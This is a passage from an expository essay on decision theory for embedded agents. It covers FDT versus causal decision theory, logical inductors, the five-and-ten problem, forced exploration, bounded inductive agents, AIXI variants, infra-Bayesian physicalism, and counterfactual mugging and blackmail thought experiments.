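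Both sides claim that their agents do better. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that agents following FDT usually leave Newcomb's problem with a million dollars. Schwarz replies that which agents do better depends on how we measure success. Someone already being blackmailed, who can avoid ruin by paying $1, does better by paying. FDT agents do better if we also count the blackmail they never receive because they would refuse to pay. Schwarz accepts that this matters to an engineer choosing what kind of agent to build, but he would rather build a causal decision theorist that cares about other people.

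*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) argues that functional decision theory (FDT) is too vague to give real recommendations, and that the recommendations people attribute to it are implausible. It also holds that a decision theory is about which decisions are sensible, not how to program an AI. In a reply, a reader calls this an attempt to win by definition and adds that some of the most accomplished philosophers, now working in industry, accept a form of FDT.

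Schwarz's reading of the rule explains why this disagreement is so persistent. On this reading, the value FDT assigns to an output of the function can depend on worlds in which the agent never performs the corresponding act. For example, FDT can recommend refusing to pay a blackmailer because of worlds in which no blackmailer appears.

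## Can the value of untaken actions be learned?

Functional decision theory relies on a graph that nobody knows how to draw in general. An agent that makes similar decisions many times might not need one. It could estimate each action's result from how earlier actions turned out. But if the world is a program, the result of an action is a logical fact, so the agent first needs sensible probabilities for logical facts it has not worked out.

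### Prices for mathematical statements

Standard probability theory does not provide probabilities for unproven mathematical statements, because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that every logical consequence of what is known is also known. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats probabilities as prices in a market. Every mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents stands for a probability of one half. Each day a slow process proves a few more theorems, and the prices change. The prices form a *logical inductor* if no trader with a fast enough strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A strategy is fast enough if a computer can work out each day's trades in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed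 power of the number of days.

Suppose a program only returns numbers below 100, but the market keeps pricing "the next output is above 100" at 20 cents. A trader who has spotted the pattern can sell those shares every day and never pay out. To prevent this, the price has to fall towards zero, and it can do so long before anyone has computed the outputs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives the general argument that a trader could exploit any prices that ignore a pattern a fast program can find. Where there seems to be no such pattern, prices settle on frequencies. For example, the price of "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" ends up at about 10 cents when *n* is large, provided late digits really are hard to predict.

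A logical inductor can also assign probabilities to statements about itself and about an agent that uses it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that its estimates of its own current probabilities become accurate without running into the usual paradoxes. They acknowledge that the algorithm wastes computing power and that its guarantees hold only in the long run. It also makes no decisions, so someone has to build an agent around it.

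The simplest such agent conditions on each action and takes the one with the highest expected payout, as evidential decision theory recommends. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, a rich trader defeats this agent by keeping the estimate for the better bill low. The trader can do this because the market cancels bets on actions the agent doesn't take. The commenter cousin_it observed that an agent with a halting oracle avoids this problem even without the chicken rule, which suggests that the problem comes from the approximation rather than the ideal. Sam Eisenstat agreed that proofs could handle the two bills, but replied that the aim was to deal with decisions where the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from past cases.

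### Forced exploration

Garrabrant considered a remedy called *epsilon-exploration*, in which the agent takes any action whose probability falls below some small number ε, and otherwise takes the action with the higher estimate. If ε is 0.01 and the market becomes more than 99% sure that the agent will take the five, the agent takes the ten. Bets on the value of taking the ten are then settled, and a trader who priced it as worthless loses money. In the long run the agent takes the ten on all but about 1% of occasions. It must keep taking the five on the rest, which loses little with banknotes but could be disastrous if one of the actions were driving off a cliff.

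Demski and Garrabrant explain that this works only if the agent cannot predict when it is about to explore. An agent that could predict this might learn that taking the ten yields 10 when it explores, yet still believe that taking it yields nothing otherwise. Its experience would never contradict this belief, because it takes the ten only when it explores. The rule avoids this problem because the agent's own certainty triggers it, much as a proof triggers the chicken rule.

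But an action taken unpredictably can have different consequences from the same action taken regularly. Demski and Garrabrant's example is an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer wants someone too honest to steal, and she is an excellent judge of character or has read the agent's source code. She may be unable to foresee a random theft, or may see no point in punishing a one-off anomaly. Suppose the job pays 100 and the goods are worth 50. An agent that steals only when it explores finds that stealing brings 150 and honesty brings 100. If it concludes that it should steal regularly, the interviewer will foresee this and won't hire it. The 150 it learned from unpredictable thefts is therefore not the value of stealing regularly.

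Garrabrant constructed a case that shows the error exactly. The agent receives the value of the bill it takes, plus $100 times the probability that its own market assigned to its taking the five. With ε at 0.01, an agent that nearly always takes the five receives about $104 on average, and one that nearly always takes the ten receives about $11. But the market sets the probability before each choice, and exploring does not change it, so the agent finds that the ten always pays $5 more and learns to take it. This is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that knows no more than the agent does. The agent conditions on its actions, as EDT recommends, but its random actions are uncorrelated with the prediction, so it acts like a causal decision theorist. Exploration has the same effect in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate the agent. The opponent can't foresee a random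 defection, so defecting scores better and the agent learns to defect, which the opponent then learns to expect.

Exploration can also make a good action look bad, as at Troll Bridge, when the troll punishes every exploratory crossing. *Passing Troll Bridge* reports that a logical inductor that assigns 100% probability to a statement as soon as it is proved will probably end up never crossing. A standard logical inductor seems able to fail too, through a new loophole related to Löb's theorem.

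*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* suggests that the search for one correct procedure has been a mistake. On this view, an agent's expectations about its actions are subjective, as probabilities are, and need to meet only a few consistency requirements to be rational. A proof that crossing leads to disaster then need not lower the value the agent gives to crossing. One proposed requirement is that the agent's expectation should match the record after enough crossings in similar circumstances. This would correct the agent at the bridge if it crossed often enough for ordinary reasons, but it doesn't limit expectations about an action the agent never takes.

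### Hypotheses that bid for decisions

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) presents a theory that does not estimate the value of untaken actions. Its agent faces a long series of decision problems. In each one, the agent chooses an option, states how much reward it expects, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory does not specify what reward the other options would have given.

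The agent draws on a collection of *hypotheses*, which are programs that recommend an option in each problem and promise a reward for following the recommendation. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* has to meet two requirements. The first is that it must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run, so if *e*<sub>t</sub> is its estimate in round *t* and *r*<sub>t</sub> is its reward,

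$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t-r_t)$$

must end up no higher than 0 as the number of rounds *T* grows. The other concerns any hypothesis that promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often. The agent must test it by following its recommendation, and may go on rejecting it only if its record gets worse without limit. The record is the sum, over the tests, of the reward received minus the reward promised.

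Together the two requirements solve the five-and-ten problem when it repeats. Suppose the reward is 0.5 for taking the five and 1 for taking the ten, and one hypothesis always recommends the ten and promises 1. The agent receives the promised 1 in every test, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0 and the agent can reject it only a finite number of times. After the last rejection, the agent's estimate is always 1. Because the agent must not overestimate, it has to receive 1 on average, which requires taking the ten nearly every time.

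Oesterheld and colleagues show that a program can meet the requirements by holding an auction in each round:

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but no more than the wealth it has.
2. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice and its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance.

In round *n*, for example, hypothesis *i* might receive 1/(*n* × *i*²). Each hypothesis's allowance adds up to an unlimited amount over time, so a hypothesis that has lost all its wealth can always afford another test. The total paid out per round shrinks towards zero, so the allowances can't keep the agent's estimates too high.

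The auction prevents the rich trader's strategy, which was to bet against the ten without the agent ever having to take it. In the auction, a hypothesis affects the choice only by recommending an option and having the agent try it. A hypothesis that favours the five can keep winning only by bidding more than the five pays, so it loses money each time.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove two guarantees about average rewards. The first is that if some option always gives at least a certain reward when the agent chooses it, and a fast program can identify that option, the agent will average at least that reward in the long run. They note that the agent therefore learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Likewise, an agent that repeatedly plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself learns to cooperate, because the copy then cooperates too and the agent always gets a reward of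 2. The second guarantee covers options whose rewards are random, or unpredictable for a reasoner with limited time. Suppose the agent can either take a fixed reward or receive the 2<sup>t</sup>-th binary digit of π in round *t*. If it cannot predict these digits better than chance, it learns to take the digit when the fixed reward is below one half, and the fixed reward when it is above.

They also describe a problem in which the usual standard for learning agents fails. One option gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. Theorists often judge a learner by its *regret*, which is how much less reward it received than the best option would have given. An agent that takes the first option receives 0.5 while the other option is nominally worth 1, and an agent that takes the second receives 0 when it could have had 0.5. A deterministic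 agent therefore always has a regret of 0.5, even though it can never receive the 1. An agent that meets the two requirements learns to take the first option nearly every time. Independent random choices would make low regret possible, but Oesterheld and colleagues object that minimising regret can require lowering the rewards the agent receives.

The guarantees are weaker when several such agents learn together. Each is sure to average at least the payoff it could secure against the worst opponent, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But for nearly every pattern of play that gives both players more than this minimum, there are two agents that meet the requirements and settle arbitrarily close to that pattern. The two might both cooperate in almost every round, or in only one round in a hundred. The security guard also falls outside the guarantees if the interviewer judges by habit, because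 a day of honest work then doesn't ensure that the agent gets paid.

Even where the guarantees apply, they hold only in the long run, not for any particular decision. The agent also aims only at the reward in the present round, regardless of the effect on later rounds. If the hypotheses are all the programs that run within a given time limit, the agent itself must take longer than that limit to run.

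### Agents that predict themselves

Another approach has been to modify AIXI to fit inside its world. The modified agents learn to predict their own actions along with everything else, so it matters what happens when an agent considers an action that its model rules out.

Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter call their version *joint AIXI* in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. It mixes together a huge class of hypotheses ν<sub>i</sub>, each with a positive weight *w*<sub>i</sub>. Each hypothesis predicts the whole sequence of actions and observations. After history *h*, joint AIXI's probability of observing *e* if it takes action *a* is, in simplified notation,

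$$\xi(e\mid h,a)=\sum_i\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h,a)}{\xi(h,a)}\;\nu_i(e\mid h,a)$$

The fraction is the weight of hypothesis *i* after the agent takes the action into account, so hypotheses under which the action was likely gain weight. This is a form of evidential decision theory.

Joint AIXI never divides by zero. Its mixture gives every action a positive probability, because for any sequence the class contains a hypothesis that allows it. But the estimated value of an action depends only on the hypotheses that allow the action, since those that rule it out get no weight. Joint AIXI can therefore misjudge an action's value as badly as the cosmic-ray agent did.

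Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI's predictions can also fail in a trivial world where the reward always equals the agent's action, 0 or 1. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that its reward will match its action. The probability it assigns to the whole series of rewards falls to zero, while for ordinary AIXI that probability stays above a fixed positive number. The hypotheses' probabilities can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output. Rescaling the mixture to add up to 1 fixes the failure, and the agent then learns every deterministic environment in the class. It is an open problem whether anything similar holds for environments with chance. It is also unclear how much the failure matters, because the proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself.

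*Self-AIXI*, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps two models, one of its environment and one of its own behaviour. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* defines the value of an action as the expected reward if the agent takes it now and then behaves as its self-model predicts. The environment model receives the present action as input, as in AIXI, and the self-model predicts only the later actions. The agent can therefore value an action it does not expect to take. Taking the action is still evidence about what the agent will do afterwards. The self-model doesn't rule out the present action, because it covers every computable strategy, including one that picks at random.

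Self-AIXI's self-predictions are sound only if its class of possible strategies includes its own. Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct such a class. Earlier results suggest that Self-AIXI then comes to act like AIXI, which plans ahead in full, but they assume that the agent is "reasonable off-policy". Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody has shown that this condition holds for any combination of strategies and environments.

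Their paper also shows why a learner may need to explore even when the truth is among its hypotheses. An agent that always does what looks best given its beliefs can fail to learn the best behaviour if it considers a very broad class of environments. With *Thompson sampling*, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Wyeth and colleagues prove that such agents eventually respond almost optimally to one another in unknown games, even if they start out unaware that other players exist.

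The embedded Bayesian agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* do not separate the two models. Each of their hypotheses is a complete universe that contains the agent. The agent updates its beliefs about which universe it is in as it learns, and because it reasons evidentially, it also treats an action it considers as evidence about which universe it is in. In the most general version, the hypotheses include every computable universe, so even an action the agent does not expect to take occurs in some of them.

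The agent's starting weights favour simple universes, which affects how it treats agents like itself. Suppose two players each run a 100-bit program. A universe in which both run the same program takes roughly 100 bits to describe, plus a little to say where it runs. A universe with a particular pair of unrelated programs takes about 200 bits, so it starts with far less weight. Meulemans and colleagues prove that starting weights of this kind always make the agent's policy informative about its environment. An agent that considers cooperating therefore has some reason to expect similar agents to cooperate, and it can rationally cooperate with its twin without reading the twin's code.

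If each agent's hypotheses include the true universe, the agents' predictions converge on what happens. The agents then approach what Meulemans and colleagues call a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which every agent responds almost optimally according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how closely its actions correlate with those of others. But accurate predictions of what happens do not test an agent's beliefs about actions it never takes, so two agents with different starting weights could keep disagreeing about what those actions would lead to.

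### Which programs does the world run?

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) try to use the agent's beliefs to work out which computations a physical universe carries out. MacAskill had doubted that physical facts settle this. In their theory, a hypothesis is a joint belief about the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs, including the agent's own.

An agent may have *Knightian uncertainty*, which means that it considers a set of probability distributions possible without assigning probabilities to them. It judges a policy by its highest expected loss under any distribution in the set.

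A step called the *bridge transform* identifies the computations that the universe runs. Roughly, it tests whether a program's output could have been different while every physical fact stayed the same. If so, the universe need not be running the program. The test requires the agent to consider more than one output possible. If the agent is already certain that 2 + 2 is 4, the test has no other output to try and always finds that the universe is running 2 + 2. Kosoy says that with ordinary probabilities the theory would imply that more or less all programs are always running.

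To evaluate a policy, the agent keeps only the possibilities in which its program behaves as the policy prescribes. Consider a program that returns 5 or 10 and receives that amount, with a loss of 0.5 for receiving 5 and 0 for receiving 10. An agent that considers both outputs possible can restrict its beliefs to "returns 5" and get a loss of 0.5, or to "returns 10" and get a loss of 0. But if the agent is certain that it returns 10, restricting its beliefs to "returns 5" leaves no possibilities. The expected loss is then 0, so returning 5 appears as good as returning 10. Kosoy concludes that an agent must have Knightian uncertainty about its own future behaviour for these counterfactuals to be meaningful.

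Kosoy and Appel require the program to match a policy only on histories that the agent really lived through, not on ones that somebody simulates with false memories, because an agent that doesn't trust its memory cannot learn anything. They describe this part of the theory as tentative, and had not yet proved improved guarantees about how well such an agent learns.

The theory also restricts which preferences an agent can have. Under its *monotonicity principle*, running more computations can never make the universe worse. So the total destruction of the universe is always the worst possible outcome, and adding a separate world can never do harm, however miserable that world is. People can easily imagine fates worse than death, and Kosoy considers this the strongest objection to the theory. The objection is serious for a procedure that has to work with any complete set of preferences.

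### When there is nothing left to learn

All these agents learn because they lack some knowledge. A logical inductor gives a useful estimate of the value of taking the ten only while it is unsure which bill the agent will take. In the limit, it assigns probability zero to any statement that PA disproves, so conditioning on such a statement again means dividing by zero. Someone with a complete description of the universe and a halting oracle is in that position from the start, and more thought will not restore the uncertainty that the estimate requires.

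She may still have evidence from other agents. If the universe contains thousands of agents choosing between the same two bills, its description records what each received, and she can compare those who took the five with those who took the ten. But she has to decide which of these choices count as the same decision. The random thief and the habitual thief perform the same act, but grouping them together misleads an agent deciding whether to steal regularly. If the decision occurs only once in the universe, she has no other cases to compare it with.

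She could instead define the best action as the one that a boundedly rational inductive agent would settle on if the problem repeated forever. This gives the right answer for the two bills. But she would have to imagine a universe that repeats the problem and put a different agent in it, so she would again be choosing which part of the world to replace. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two different learners, the definition would not give a single answer, because some pairs of learners that meet every requirement end up almost always cooperating and others almost always defecting.

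## Should the question be about policies or programs instead of actions?

If an agent takes the $5, we can still say that a different agent in its place would have taken the $10 and ended up with $5 more. This suggests a way to define the best action without considering what an agent would get by doing something it does not do. We put each possible program in the agent's place, leave the rest of the world unchanged, and define the best action as whatever the most successful program does.

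### Filling the gap

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, developed a formal version of this idea as a measure of intelligence for agents that their environment computes and can modify. MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview, puts it more simply. It starts with a realistic environment that contains a block of computer memory of some length. A designer outside the environment then chooses a program to put in the block. If the universe is deterministic and the designer knows it completely, the choice is

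$$p^*=\arg\max_{p\,:\,\ell(p)\le L}u(W[p])$$

Here *L* is the size of the block in bits, ℓ(*p*) is the length of program *p*, *W*[*p*] is the history that follows when the block contains *p*, and *u* is the utility of that history. *W* is defined for every program, including those the block never contains, so it is the kind of function Alexei has and Emmy lacks. Only finitely many programs fit in the block, so a theorist with unlimited computing power could try them all.

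This method avoids proof-based UDT's mistake about the program that always returns Low, because a program that returns High gets more in the same place. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent. The method gives the same result whether or not the rock is an agent, because the result is only that something else in its place would have done better.

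But someone still has to choose the gap, including when it opens. Soares and Fallenstein consider an agent about to play the Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy. If we can rewrite one machine after the copying, we should make it defect, because the other machine's code won't change. If we write the program before the copying, we should make it cooperate, because both machines will then run what we wrote and each will get 2 instead of 1. The universe and the preferences are the same in both cases.

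The best program's action can also be a bad one for the original agent. Take the agent whose chip overheats if it works out the long plan. The best program stores the finished plan and prints it without having to work it out. The original agent doesn't have the plan stored and would overheat working it out, so it should give the short answer.

*Embedded vs. External Decision Problems* describes how an outsider can evaluate agents by comparing their programs, even when an agent's code allows only one decision. An updateless agent always takes one box in Newcomb's problem, so asking what it would have scored by taking both makes little sense, but the outsider can still compare it with an agent that takes both. This comparison tells a designer which agent to build, but an agent that already exists may be unable to do what the better one does.

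### Worlds that reward code

Comparing programs gives odd results when the world responds to an agent's code rather than to what the agent does. *Problematic Problems for TDT* gives an example called Discrimination. A predictor called Omega presents the two boxes from Newcomb's problem, but leaves the opaque one empty if it detects that the agent runs *timeless decision theory* (TDT), a forerunner of FDT. Otherwise, it puts $1 million in that box. An agent running TDT can get at most $1,000, while any other agent can get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. The difference is due to Omega's prejudice and doesn't measure how well either agent chooses.

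The definition can also give the wrong action in such a world. Suppose a universe pays $100 to one particular program, which takes the five, and pays every other program the value of the bill it takes. The best program takes the five, so taking the five is the best action under the definition. But any other program that takes the five gets $5 when it could have had $10.

One response is to consider only fair problems, where the way an agent decides does not affect its reward. *Problematic Problems for TDT* adds that what the agent would choose in other problems must not affect the reward either. This excludes Discrimination, but it may exclude too much, because people often reward or punish others for what they would do in situations that never arise. For example, an employer might turn down an applicant who would steal if nobody were watching.

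A policy specifies more than an action and less than a program. It includes what the agent would do in situations that don't arise, but not how its code produces those responses. If programs with the same policy always get the same payout, the theorist can rank policies and disregard the code.

Demski and Garrabrant give a reason to care about an agent's whole pattern of responses. Suppose a predictor announces which way an agent will go, and the agent would go left on hearing "left" and right on hearing "right". Either prediction would come true, so the predictor can steer the agent by choosing which to announce. If the agent would go right whatever it heard, the predictor could make only one accurate prediction.

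### The value of a secret

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the choice of policies with a card game. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability *p* that the card is high. Alice loses *p*² dollars whatever the card is. Bob loses *p*² if the card is low and (1 − *p*)² if it is high. If he believes the card is high with probability *q*, his expected loss is

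$$(1-q)p^2+q(1-p)^2$$

which is smallest when *p* = *q*, so he does best by stating what he believes. He is good at reasoning about Alice, but he sits in another room and can't read her face. They play only once.

Alice sees a low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing, which is the best result the game allows. But if she would show a low card, Bob can infer from a hidden card that it is high. With two possible cards and two possible actions, she has four policies:

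| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Show only a low card | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Show only a high card | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Always show | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |

Never showing the card is best on average, even compared with choosing at random. If Bob understands her policy, his stated probability averages one half, so her average loss is a quarter plus the variance of that probability. Anything he learns about the card increases the variance.

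To follow this reasoning, Alice has to consider what would have happened if she had seen a high card. Demski and Garrabrant call this an *observation counterfactual*. Under UDT, Alice follows the policy that would have seemed wisest before she looked, so she keeps the card hidden.

The objection is that Alice has already seen her card. She knows it is low, she will never play again, and showing it saves her 25 cents. Showing it would hurt only an Alice with a high card, who does not exist.

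### Paying after the coin has landed

Demski and Garrabrant regard the card game as equivalent to *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), where this objection is harder to ignore. Omega, a perfectly honest predictor, has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. You had never heard of the game before the toss, and you will never meet Omega again.

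Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. After the toss, paying costs $100 and gains nothing. One commenter argued that paying could no longer improve the chance of getting the $10,000. Another replied that if you want to be someone who pays in this situation, you have to pay when the situation arises.

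A further commenter invented No-mega, which gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Let *r* be the probability, judged in advance, of meeting No-mega instead of Omega. Paying is then the better policy when

$$4{,}950\,(1-r)>10{,}000\,r$$

which means when *r* is below about 0.33. Someone who has already met Omega may think No-mega no longer matters, but a policy chosen in advance has to take both into account. Defenders of paying answered that someone facing Omega has far more reason to believe in it than in No-mega. This seems right, but it lets an observation decide which possibilities count while forbidding the result of the toss to do the same. They owe an account of where the line falls.

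The theorist's complete knowledge of the universe makes this harder. Nesov asks readers to assume that the coin is deterministic, so a complete description of the universe includes the fact that it lands tails. If she puts a paying program in the gap, it loses $100, while a refusing program loses nothing. The $4,950 figure depends on heads having a probability of one half, which her description doesn't include. She could use the agent's beliefs from before the toss, but she would have to justify choosing that moment.

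Some of the difficulty remains even if the problem is changed so that both results of the toss cost money. Suppose Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives $10,000 to anyone who would have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always pays gains $9,900 for certain, while someone who always refuses gains nothing, which is a strong argument for paying over refusing. But a theorist who knows that the coin landed tails would prefer a program that pays on heads and refuses on tails, because it gains the full $10,000.

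### Two kinds of blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein argue for policies using an example that doesn't involve a coin toss. In *counterfactual blackmail*, a researcher obtains the source code of a rich artificial agent that trades on the stock market, and she can predict the agent perfectly. She has written a virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. Once she releases it, it stays inactive for a day, and the agent can stop it only by sending her $100 million. She is cautious and will release it only if she is quite sure the agent will pay.

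After the release, CDT recommends paying, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the agent's policy were to refuse, she would never release it, and the agent would lose nothing. The agent's policy determines whether the threat arrives, unlike in evidential blackmail, where refusing could not prevent the scandal.

Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent that chooses policies can always imitate one that only responds to its observations, but the reverse is not always possible. If we judge both agents from the beginning, choosing policies can therefore only help.

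A CDT agent would agree if asked early enough. Before the researcher takes the code, CDT recommends that the agent rewrite itself to refuse, because this would cause her to read code that refuses. If the agent were otherwise certain to face the blackmail, it would pay almost $100 million to make this change.

In *retro blackmail*, the researcher already has the agent's original code. The agent can still rewrite itself before she decides whether to release the virus, and she uses the original code to predict whether it will. The agent would again do better to make itself refuse, because she would foresee the change and leave it alone.

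Under CDT, the agent should not bind itself. The researcher's prediction comes from the old code, which the agent can no longer causally affect. If the prediction is that the agent will bind itself, the virus won't come and the change makes no difference. If the prediction is that it won't, the virus will come, and a bound agent will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that an agent certain of the second prediction would pay $49 million to avoid the change. It would then pay the ransom too, losing $149 million in total, while an agent that bound itself would have lost nothing.

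### The same preferences at different times

One might hope that an intelligent agent would correct its own decision theory, so that nobody else had to find the right one. Soares and Fallenstein argue that it might not, using a Prisoner's Dilemma with four steps:

1. The agent may rewrite itself.
2. Someone copies it.
3. Each copy may rewrite itself.
4. The copies play.

At step 1, a CDT agent rewrites itself to cooperate. This will cause both copies to cooperate, so the agent gets 2 instead of 1. If it misses this chance, then at step 3 each copy still has the same goals but leaves itself unchanged and defects, because by then neither copy can affect the other.

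More generally, a CDT agent would rewrite itself to do whatever looks best by causal counterfactuals evaluated at the time of the rewrite. In Newcomb's problem, it would then take only one box if the prediction was made after the rewrite, but would still take both if the prediction was made before. Anyone with its original code could put it in the second situation.

Soares and Fallenstein conclude that maximising expected utility does not by itself define the best action. They hold that what an agent is optimising depends on both its preferences and its method of constructing counterfactuals, which together they call its *optimization target*. A CDT agent's target changes between steps 1 and 3 even though its preferences stay the same. They say EDT is unstable for similar reasons.

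A defender of CDT can reply that the shift is reasonable, because the agent can influence two machines at step 1 and only one at step 3. The instability alone does not refute this reply, but it shows that the agent would give up something to stop its later self from following CDT, even though both have the same preferences and neither has made a mistake by CDT's own standard.

### Policies that the agent does not follow

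Switching from actions to policies only partly repairs CDT. Soares and Fallenstein note that CDT applied to policies refuses in counterfactual blackmail but still pays in retro blackmail. It pays because it holds the researcher's prediction fixed when it considers other policies, much as ordinary CDT holds a copy's action fixed. To refuse in both, the agent needs counterfactuals in which the prediction changes along with its algorithm's output.

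Yudkowsky and Soares apply counterfactuals of this kind in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The predictor is 99% reliable and fills the second box only if it predicts that the agent would take just that box on seeing it full. An agent that sees the million and follows CDT or EDT takes both boxes, so the predictor rarely shows such an agent a full box. An FDT agent considers each possible response to a full box without taking for granted that the box is full. If it takes both boxes whenever the second is empty, the values are

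$$\begin{aligned}\text{take one when full:}\quad &0.99\times 1{,}000{,}000+0.01\times 1{,}000=990{,}010\\ \text{take both when full:}\quad &0.99\times 1{,}000+0.01\times 1{,}001{,}000=11{,}000\end{aligned}$$

The agent therefore takes one box. When it imagines taking both, it pictures a world where it would probably have seen an empty box, although it is looking at a full one. To calculate the second value, it needs to know that the prediction depends on its function. The missing graph is supposed to show this dependence.

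A causal decision theorist can object that, with the money in plain sight, taking both boxes is better by $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that every method of constructing hypotheticals has its own notion of when one action *dominates* another (is sometimes better and never worse), so dominance can't settle which method is right. They prefer to judge decision theories by how much utility their followers tend to get, but this again means comparing different agents in the same gap.

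Defining a policy also requires a list of possible observations. Demski and Garrabrant warn that UDT makes sense only if the agent's earlier self can foresee every situation, and a real embedded agent has to think of possibilities it had not considered before. A theorist with a complete description of the universe avoids this problem, but a deterministic agent still has exactly one policy, just as it takes exactly one action. If its code makes it refuse blackmail, "if its policy were to pay, the researcher would release the virus" is a counterpossible. In the choice between the five and the ten, the agent observes nothing beforehand, so the two candidate policies are the same as the two actions, and the one it does not follow has no value until someone supplies a rule for evaluating it.

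## What must a solution say about counterfactuals, and could it be wrong?

When a rule assigns values to actions that an agent does not take, nobody can check those values by observing the universe, because the actions never happen. But every method so far has failed in at least one case, and these failures show what an acceptable rule would have to do.

### What the failures require

The description of the universe may list only particles, or it may be a program that prints one number, so the rule has to identify the agent in it. The rule also has to identify everything that would change with the agent's choice, because cooperating with a twin is best only if the twin would then cooperate too. Demski and Garrabrant compare the five-and-ten problem to cutting one agent-shaped piece out of the world. In Newcomblike problems, which involve copies or predictors, several pieces have roughly that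 shape. They mention the idea that an agent fully controls its exact copies, with control dropping sharply as the resemblance weakens, but they leave open how this would work.

The rule has to identify the agent's options as well as the agent. It also has to give every option a value, even one the agent provably won't take, for which conditioning gives 0/0. The cosmic-ray case adds the requirement that this value depend on what the action would lead to, not on what might cause it.

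For the action the agent does take, the description already contains the outcome, and the rule should return it. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski makes this an axiom. If *C*(*A* | *B*) means that *A* would be the case if *B* were, then

$$C(A\mid B)\ \&\ B\ \rightarrow\ A$$

If an agent believes that taking the ten would yield $10, and it takes the ten, it must either receive $10 or give up the belief. The axiom therefore lets an agent test a belief about an action by taking that action, but it doesn't limit beliefs about actions the agent doesn't take.

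Demski shows how much this leaves open with a small, repeated version of Newcomb's problem. One box holds $1, and the other holds $10 if a perfect predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box. The agent considers two hypotheses about what its actions lead to. Under the causal hypothesis, the contents stay the same whatever it does, and under the logical hypothesis, they match its choice. If *p* is the agent's probability of taking one box, the hypotheses give these values:

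| | Causal hypothesis | Logical hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 10*p* | 10 |
| Take both | 1 + 10*p* | 1 |

When the agent is certain what it will do, the hypotheses give the same value for that action and different values for the other. When *p* is a half, they give different values for both actions, but the outcome can still fit both hypotheses. Suppose the agent takes one box and receives $10. The logical hypothesis predicted exactly this, and the causal hypothesis allowed for it, since its value of $5 was an average of $10 and $0. Now that the agent knows the box was full, the causal hypothesis implies that taking both would have paid $11, which can never be tested. Demski suspects that an agent could go on believing the causal hypothesis forever, though he lists this as something still to verify.

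The rule must also avoid explosion, in which a contradiction implies every statement. A commenter on Jessica Taylor's *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* describes two ways to do this, using the example of whether the floor would be wet if a vase had not broken. One is to add "the vase is not broken" to everything we know, including that it is broken, and look for a logic that tolerates the contradiction. The other, which Pearl's method follows, is to delete or edit the conflicting facts before drawing conclusions. Different edits can give different answers. The commenter welcomes this as freedom for the designer, but it is a problem for a theorist trying to identify the best action, because she could get whichever answer she liked by choosing her edits.

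The rule must also prevent the self-confirming errors seen in the five-and-ten problem, where an action gets a low value merely because the agent will not take it.

Finally, a solution should reach the same verdict for any two descriptions of the same universe. An agent that searches for short proofs can fail this requirement when someone rewrites its universe in an equivalent form that is harder to predict. Causal methods can fail it too. In the discussion of *$1000 USD Prize Circular Dependency of Counterfactuals*, Taylor imagines a demon that destroys the universe if it finds a violation of the laws of physics. The laws always hold, so the demon never acts and its presence should make no difference. But if choosing differently would have required a small miracle, the demon would have noticed it and destroyed the universe, whichever other action the agent took.

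"The same universe" is hard to define here. Suppose an agent chooses the five, so its universe prints 5, while a second universe ignores the agent and always prints 5. PA can prove that the two programs print the same number. But if the agent had chosen the ten, the first would have printed 10 and the second 5, so a rule that treated them as equivalent would misjudge one of them. For our purposes, two descriptions are equivalent if they would give the same results whatever the agent did. That condition is itself counterfactual, so we can't apply the requirement until we have decided which part of each description to vary.

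### Disputes and a conflict

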